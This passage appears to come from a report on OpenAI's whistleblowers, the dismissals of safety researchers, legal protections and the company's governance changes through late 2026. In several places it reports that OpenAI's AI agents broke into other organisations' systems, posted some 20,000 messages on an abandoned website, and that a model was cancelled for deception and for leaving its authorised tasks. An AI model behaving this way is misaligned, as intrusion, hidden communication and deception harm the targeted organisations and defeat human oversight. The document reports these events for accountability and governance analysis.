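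There is a good case for his view, because any group can call itself a safety organisation, and the law does not require it to keep secrets securely or to investigate what it learns. A public agency is accountable for both. The argument is less persuasive when the company has invited the organisation to investigate. The Right to Warn signatories wanted companies to give staff a route to an independent body with relevant expertise, and METR is close to such a body. A narrow law could protect people who give an invited investigator information relevant to its inquiry. The pending federal bill would not, because it covers only reports to officials, Congress and people inside the company.

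Korbak might argue that talking to METR was an internal report, since METR was working on OpenAI's own investigation. That argument would be hard to make, because California's law refers to managers and employees, and METR's staff were neither. Balesni's discussions with executives seem more likely to qualify for protection. If he warned them of a danger that SB 53 covers, or of a breach of the law, that warning could be a protected disclosure even if his contact with outsiders was not.

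Taking evidence about the break-ins to a public authority was also a safer option for the three. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week that news of the dismissals broke, as part of an inquiry into security incidents involving its models. Their letter does not mention reporting to any public authority.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Because employment is at-will, OpenAI can lawfully dismiss someone for a mistaken reason, a petty one or none at all. To win a retaliation case, a fired researcher has to show that the law protected a particular report, that the people who made the decision knew about it, and that it contributed to the dismissal. Showing that the company was unfair or that its rules were vague is not enough.

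If Aschenbrenner could prove what he says OpenAI told him, he would have unusually direct evidence that his memo contributed to his dismissal. But in 2024 California protected reports of lawbreaking, and poor security need not break any law. The federal bill would fit his complaint much better because it covers weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A report by Beiermeister about child exploitation could be protected if she reasonably believed the company was breaking the law, but the only public evidence connecting it to her dismissal is the timing.

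Allegations that an employee mishandled confidential information are especially hard to answer. Safety researchers handle such information every day, often in a hurry, so a manager who searches a critic's messages for long enough will probably find a breach. But an employee who expects to be fired for misconduct could also raise a safety concern in the hope that the dismissal will look like retaliation.

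SB 53 helps covered employees by making the employer prove, once they have shown a link, that it would have dismissed them anyway. In the October case, these records would do most to settle the matter:

- **The date the investigation began, and why.** An inquiry that started with a suspected leak in August would be hard to blame on posts in September. One that started with the posts would be strong evidence of retaliation.
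- **How OpenAI treated other people.** Other staff may have talked to METR just as freely, or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed. If the company only warned them, it would have to explain why it fired these three.
- **What the decision-makers wrote to each other.** They may have discussed the researchers' public statements, or only the security of the information.
- **Written rules and approvals.** Messages between Balesni and his managers would show what they had allowed, and any written terms for METR's work would show what Korbak could discuss.
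- **What the three actually shared or opened.** METR has its side of the correspondence with Korbak but declined to comment to Huo. IT records should show when Wang asked to lose her access.

OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence. A court could order it to produce the records, but some might be protected as discussions with lawyers. The Safety and Security Committee could act sooner by asking an independent lawyer to examine the evidence and publish only the conclusions. As of early December, there is no publicly known lawsuit by the three or outside review of their dismissals.

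### Thirty whistleblowers in other industries

Five disputed dismissals at one company are too few to show how risky it is to speak up. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at older cases to find out what happens to whistleblowers and what persuades them to come forward. They drew 30 names at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. None involved a modern AI company.

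The researchers spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes per case reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 details about each. These included the person's job, the wrongdoing, whom the person told first and last, any punishment, and the likely motives. They left a field blank when the evidence was thin, so many of the results are ranges.

At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and the sources are unclear about another three, so the rate is 57–67%. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30%, and 27–37% experienced harassment. Four received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of about half, but it helped the careers of at least five, including the campaigner Erin Brockovich.

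One of the 30 was David Lochridge, whom OceanGate fired in 2018 after he reported safety problems with its Titan submersible. OceanGate then sued him, partly over confidential information. Titan imploded in 2023, killing all five people on board. An employer's complaint about secrecy, even if sincere or correct, is therefore not evidence of whether the warning was right.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. Because people may flatter themselves, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at what colleagues in the same position had done. Motives were often mixed, and at least a third of the whistleblowers also bore a grudge. Money was one motive in 27% of cases, even though only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. The deterrents whistleblowers had to overcome included fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt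 that anyone would act, each present in at least 40% of cases.

Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually told someone outside. People seem to turn to outsiders when nobody responds. OpenAI's staff can take concerns to a regulator or Congress, but the company treats giving confidential evidence to the press as misconduct.

Only four people sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two were later exposed. Beri and Baker think the number is low because of how they chose their cases, since a whistleblower who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous. They also suspect that stress led some people to neglect protecting themselves.

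The same problem affects the figure for retaliation. Neither list would include people whose managers listened and quietly fixed the fault, which makes whistleblowing look more dangerous than it is. The lists would also miss people who were fired before their warning reached anyone, which makes it look safer. Choosing famous cases probably raises the figure overall, because punishment makes a better story. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The study is good evidence that retaliation is common in prominent cases, but it does not show that a researcher at OpenAI who raises concerns has a two-in-three chance of being punished.

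### What the 90% figure measures

AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who reported concerns internally make up over 90% of retaliation cases. This figure doesn't measure how often internal reporting leads to retaliation, because it leaves out everyone who reported a problem and came to no harm.

Suppose 950 employees report internally and 50 go to a regulator, and employers retaliate against 10% of the first group (95 people) and 20% of the second (10 people). Internal reporters would then make up 95 of the 105 retaliation cases, or just over 90%, even though going to the regulator was twice as risky.

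A real comparison would need the number of people who used each route, including those who were never punished. Beri and Baker count how many people first reported internally and how many suffered retaliation, but not how many people were in both groups. Kohn and colleagues' figure does support the more modest conclusion that a law covering only reports to regulators would miss most of the people who end up in retaliation cases. The Supreme Court left Dodd-Frank with that gap in 2018.

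### Which protections AI workers now have

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports from AI insiders. Most would help someone who tells the authorities that a company is breaking the rules, but they would do little for someone like Korbak, whose dispute with OpenAI was about how to work with an outside organisation.

| What they recommend | What AI workers in the United States have in December 2026 |
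|---|---|
| A large share of any fine as a reward | Only under existing schemes such as the SEC's, and only if the company broke the laws those schemes cover |
| Fines high enough to deter companies | Weak. California's highest fine under SB 53 is $1 million |
| A ban on retaliation, ideally with active enforcement | Partial. It depends on the state, the job and the kind of report, and the federal bill has not passed |
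| Protection from violence | No scheme specific to AI |
| Secure, anonymous reporting | Mostly, for covered employees at large developers, who must have an anonymous internal channel |
| An office with enough staff to examine reports | No dedicated office. California's attorney general takes reports among many other duties |
| Publicity, training and signs that the system works | Partial. Companies must tell staff their rights, but no successful case is publicly known |
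| Official advice for people unsure whether to report | No. Nonprofits such as AIWI offer it instead |

Since 2024, anonymous reporting has improved the most and financial rewards for whistleblowers have improved the least. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects because of their information. California's highest fine is $1 million, so the same share would be $100,000 to $300,000, less than a year's pay for many AI researchers. Beri and Baker think AI insiders may need a larger share than the SEC offers, since they could be giving up very lucrative careers in a close-knit industry. They also warn that companies might use a generous reward scheme as an argument against outside audits.

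Staffing could matter as much as money, because so many whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act. In 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips and paid awards to 47 people. Its whistleblower team reportedly has 30 to 50 employees, so it received at least 500 tips per employee. An AI office would probably get far fewer tips, but judging whether a model is dangerous takes expertise that governments find hard to hire. The people with the most expertise often work for the companies under suspicion.

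## Whether the public learned more and OpenAI acted differently

Former OpenAI employees have told the public a lot about the company since 2024, though outsiders could check only part of it. OpenAI has also become more cautious in some ways, mainly in the autumn of 2026, after its models broke into other organisations' systems. Attorneys general, competitors and the break-ins did more to cause this change than the former employees did.

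### What insiders told senators and a judge

When Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, his most important new claim was that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4. His written statement gave no dates or documents, so only someone with access to OpenAI's security records could check it. He also said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous abilities, but he did not name a launch. Unnamed sources had already described Superalignment's struggle for resources, but Saunders told Congress about it under his own name.

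Two years after chairing that hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman with more questions. He asked why OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research data on only one week of the operation behind the Hugging Face break-in, how it had missed nearly 20,000 messages that its agents had posted on an abandoned German website, and when its Safety and Security Committee had heard about the breaches.

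Most of his evidence came from METR's published report, journalists and the outside researchers who had found the website. Insiders supplied two details. An unnamed employee had told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while". Korbak, who still worked at OpenAI, had posted about the new Astra model, which the company admitted was harder to monitor.

In April 2025 twelve former employees submitted an amicus brief, a filing from people who are not parties to a case, in Musk's lawsuit. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them. Todor Markov, a former researcher who had moved to Anthropic, added a declaration that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees", according to Fortune (2025). The court refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions the court had to decide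 at that stage. By then the press had reported the accusations.

The public learned much more when Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Campbell testified about the 2023 board crisis or its aftermath. But the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge then dismissed his claims, OPB reported, so no court has decided whether the former directors were right about Altman. The evidence came out because Musk, a billionaire with his own AI company, could afford to take OpenAI to trial, which few former employees could have done.

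### The campaign to keep the nonprofit in control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The PBC would run OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

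On 23 April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. Kokotajlo and Hilton, who had both signed the Right to Warn letter, were among the nine, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. The group, called Not For Private Gain (2025), asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI explain how its planned restructuring would serve its charitable purpose, and to stop the restructuring so that the nonprofit stayed in control.

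The letter's signatories quoted OpenAI's founding documents and Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he listed nonprofit control, capped profits and an independent board among the company's safeguards. They revealed no secrets, but anyone could check the quotations, which made the letter harder to dismiss than an accusation about a private conversation.

OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would "be strengthened" and that some of "these former employees" now worked at Anthropic. The organisers answered that none of the letter's signatories worked there. Markov did, but he had taken part only in the court case.

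OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| Safeguard the signatories wanted to keep | In OpenAI's December 2024 plan? | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Directors owe the public a duty that attorneys general can enforce | No | Yes for the nonprofit's directors, but they control less of the business than before |
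| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | No | No cap. The nonprofit has 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and may get more shares |
| Most directors are independent | No commitment | Yes, though the PBC's board judges who is independent |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it | Not by default | Still in OpenAI's Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation |

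The signatories failed to stop the restructuring and lost two of the six safeguards outright. The most valuable thing they kept was the nonprofit's say over safety. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety.

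The committee already had this power. The agreement refers to an unpublished resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. OpenAI had set up the committee in May 2024, within weeks of the resignations of Sutskever and Leike, which may have contributed to the decision. The attorneys general later made the committee's powers much harder to take away.

The nonprofit may make little use of its control. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to want the PBC to move quickly. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia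 Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit's board tried to in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, but his return within days supports Weissman's point.

### Why OpenAI dropped its first plan

OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025, twelve days after the letter, that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had started work long before the letter. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, and California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted a year and a half. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

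OpenAI was under other pressure too. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta on 9 April. OpenAI's formal *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". Musk was suing the company and had tried to buy it. In February the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special powers over the new board, possibly to fend off his bid. So two months before the former employees wrote their letter, OpenAI already had a selfish reason to keep the nonprofit in charge.

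OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank, so a long fight would have put some of that money at risk. Goldman reported that OpenAI needed approval from both attorneys general. The deadline gave the attorneys general a great deal of leverage, and they are the best explanation for the reversal.

The former employees may have had more influence on the detailed terms. The April petitioners had focused on whether the nonprofit would get a fair price for its assets, while the letter's signatories asked who would control AGI. Over the next five months, the attorneys general negotiated commitments on that subject. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", and the signatories had listed the Charter's promise to stop competing among their six safeguards. But the Charter was public,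 so her office could have found it without the former employees, and Jennings's announcement does not mention their letter.

### Safety teams and their leaders after 2024

While the attorneys general were protecting the nonprofit's committee, OpenAI kept reorganising the safety staff inside the business. It had formed the Mission Alignment team in 2024 to keep AGI development true to the company's mission. The team had seven members when OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and became chief futurist, according to Tech Brew. The same week, research scientist Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules".

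Achiam, who had criticised the Right to Warn letter in 2024, left in July. He still did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. But after the October dismissals he said OpenAI had disclosed too little, because whether such drastic action was justified depended on what kind of information the three had mishandled. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported his comments in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

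OpenAI made a larger change when Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems since 2024, left that same month. His work had included the tests for dangerous abilities under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

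The merger could help or harm safety. A vice president responsible for both research and safety can change how OpenAI builds a model, which the small Mission Alignment team probably couldn't do. But she also has to settle any conflict between the two, and her colleagues will judge her partly by how fast research progresses. An early test came in September, when Jain said publicly that a new model was not good enough to release.

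### David Robinson's resignation essay

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had quit OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the safety team's work on transparency, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

Robinson objected to the company's culture more than to any particular rule. OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. Robinson thought this had become too dangerous as models grew more capable. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers plan slowly and build in several layers of protection so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster.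 "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he added (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. A spokesperson said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and the company had held back a model that same week. Robinson could still be right, because finding a serious fault just before launch prevents one accident but doesn't necessarily mean the developer is planning any better for the next.

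His main example, the Hugging Face break-in, was already public, and press accounts of the essay mention no new incident. The essay did add the judgement of someone who had seen 12 launches from the inside. Leike had made much the same complaint in May 2024, which suggests that the culture had not changed much since then, at least for some of the people responsible for safety.

Some readers were cynical, and one proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how much they have sold. This would be useful to know because a critic who still holds OpenAI shares could lose money by damaging the company, which makes their criticism more credible than if they had sold them all.

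### Incident reports, a cancelled model and outside assessors

OpenAI has told the public more about its models' failures than anyone who left in 2024 has. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It also warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents and stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

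OpenAI did not always disclose these incidents promptly. Blumenthal wrote that, according to the researchers who found the German website, OpenAI seemed to have known about it by June and to have cut off its agents' access. OpenAI first disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and the researchers discovered the messages on the website after that. Readers of a company's own incident reports can't tell which incidents it has left out.

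In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's conduct has changed, because a company loses money and prestige when it cancels a launch weeks away. But the delay was short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee was involved in the decision.

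On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Two of them have described their terms:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
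- **Transluce** will work on site for six weeks, checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

This is far more access than METR and Redwood had in the summer, when they got six days. But Altman had promised on 12 September to give evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and these assessors can see only what their agreed scope allows. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell well short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

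The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI restricted its access or cut something important from a report, Apollo could at least tell readers that its work had been incomplete. Anthropic went further with METR in October, when it gave six of METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them.

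### What current staff said together

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI, about a third of the total. Only four current OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier, all anonymously.

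The 2026 signatories asked the government for help with a problem that company leaders also acknowledged, whereas those of 2024 had challenged their employers' secrecy. Signing was also safer in 2026 because so many others signed. The timing probably helped too, because OpenAI had disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier. Given these differences, the larger number of signatories doesn't show that speaking up had become a hundred times easier.

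The letter showed the public how many insiders shared a concern, which a resignation cannot do. It is much harder to dismiss 394 people who stayed as unusual or disgruntled than one person who left, even at a company with thousands of employees. By October Altman had backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. Agreeing was easier for him than it would have been a year before because hundreds of his own staff had already asked for something similar, though he was also responding to a competitor.

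### What best explains each change

| Change | Likeliest main cause | What insiders contributed |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit kept control (2025) | The law, through two attorneys general | A public argument about who should control AGI |
| Sworn evidence about the 2023 board crisis (2026) | Musk's lawsuit | Testimony from former staff and directors |
| Published incident reports (2026) | The incidents, and outsiders who discovered some of them | Staff investigated the incidents, and one spoke to TIME |
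| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled (2026) | Bad test results, soon after the break-ins | Safety staff were responsible for the tests |
| Outside assessors (2026) | Competition with Anthropic, and the incidents | Korbak and Balesni had worked with outside evaluators |
| Altman's support for a slowdown (2026) | Competition, since Amodei made the call | 394 staff had already signed a similar request |

Altman's pledge to let in outside assessors is the hardest change to explain. Anthropic had already pledged to let evaluators in, and Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response. But it also came three days after Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had restricted METR, and two months after the break-in made outside checks look necessary. The departures of 2024 seem much less important here, since Anthropic had no exodus of safety staff that year and still made its pledge first.

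The effects of competition and of the insiders overlap, though, because some of Anthropic's competitive pressure on OpenAI comes from former OpenAI employees, including Leike.

Insiders' influence is also easier to miss than that of an attorney general, who announces a signed agreement. The public doesn't see a safety researcher persuade a manager to run one more test, or know that a board member remembered a resignation letter when voting on a launch. The table may therefore understate insiders' influence, particularly for GPT-6.1.

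These records would help to separate the causes:

- **The attorneys general's files from October 2024 to May 2025.** If their staff had already demanded nonprofit control before 23 April, the former employees' letter did not cause the reversal. Drafts from the following months would show whether any of the final terms came from it.
- **The Safety and Security Committee's minutes.** They would show when it learned of the break-ins, whether it or management cancelled GPT-6.1, and whether OpenAI has ever rejected its advice. Blumenthal has asked for any recommendations the company turned down.
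- **Internal messages about each incident report.** A decision to publish made before a journalist or outside researcher got in touch would count in favour of OpenAI's own change of heart.
- **Drafts of the assessors' agreements.** Comparing them with Altman's September pledge would reveal who narrowed the access, and whether the reason was security, cost or fear of embarrassment.
- **Test results and launch decisions from before the break-ins.** If OpenAI released earlier models that had done as badly as GPT-6.1, the incidents probably changed its standards. If no earlier model had done so badly, it may simply have applied the standards it already had.
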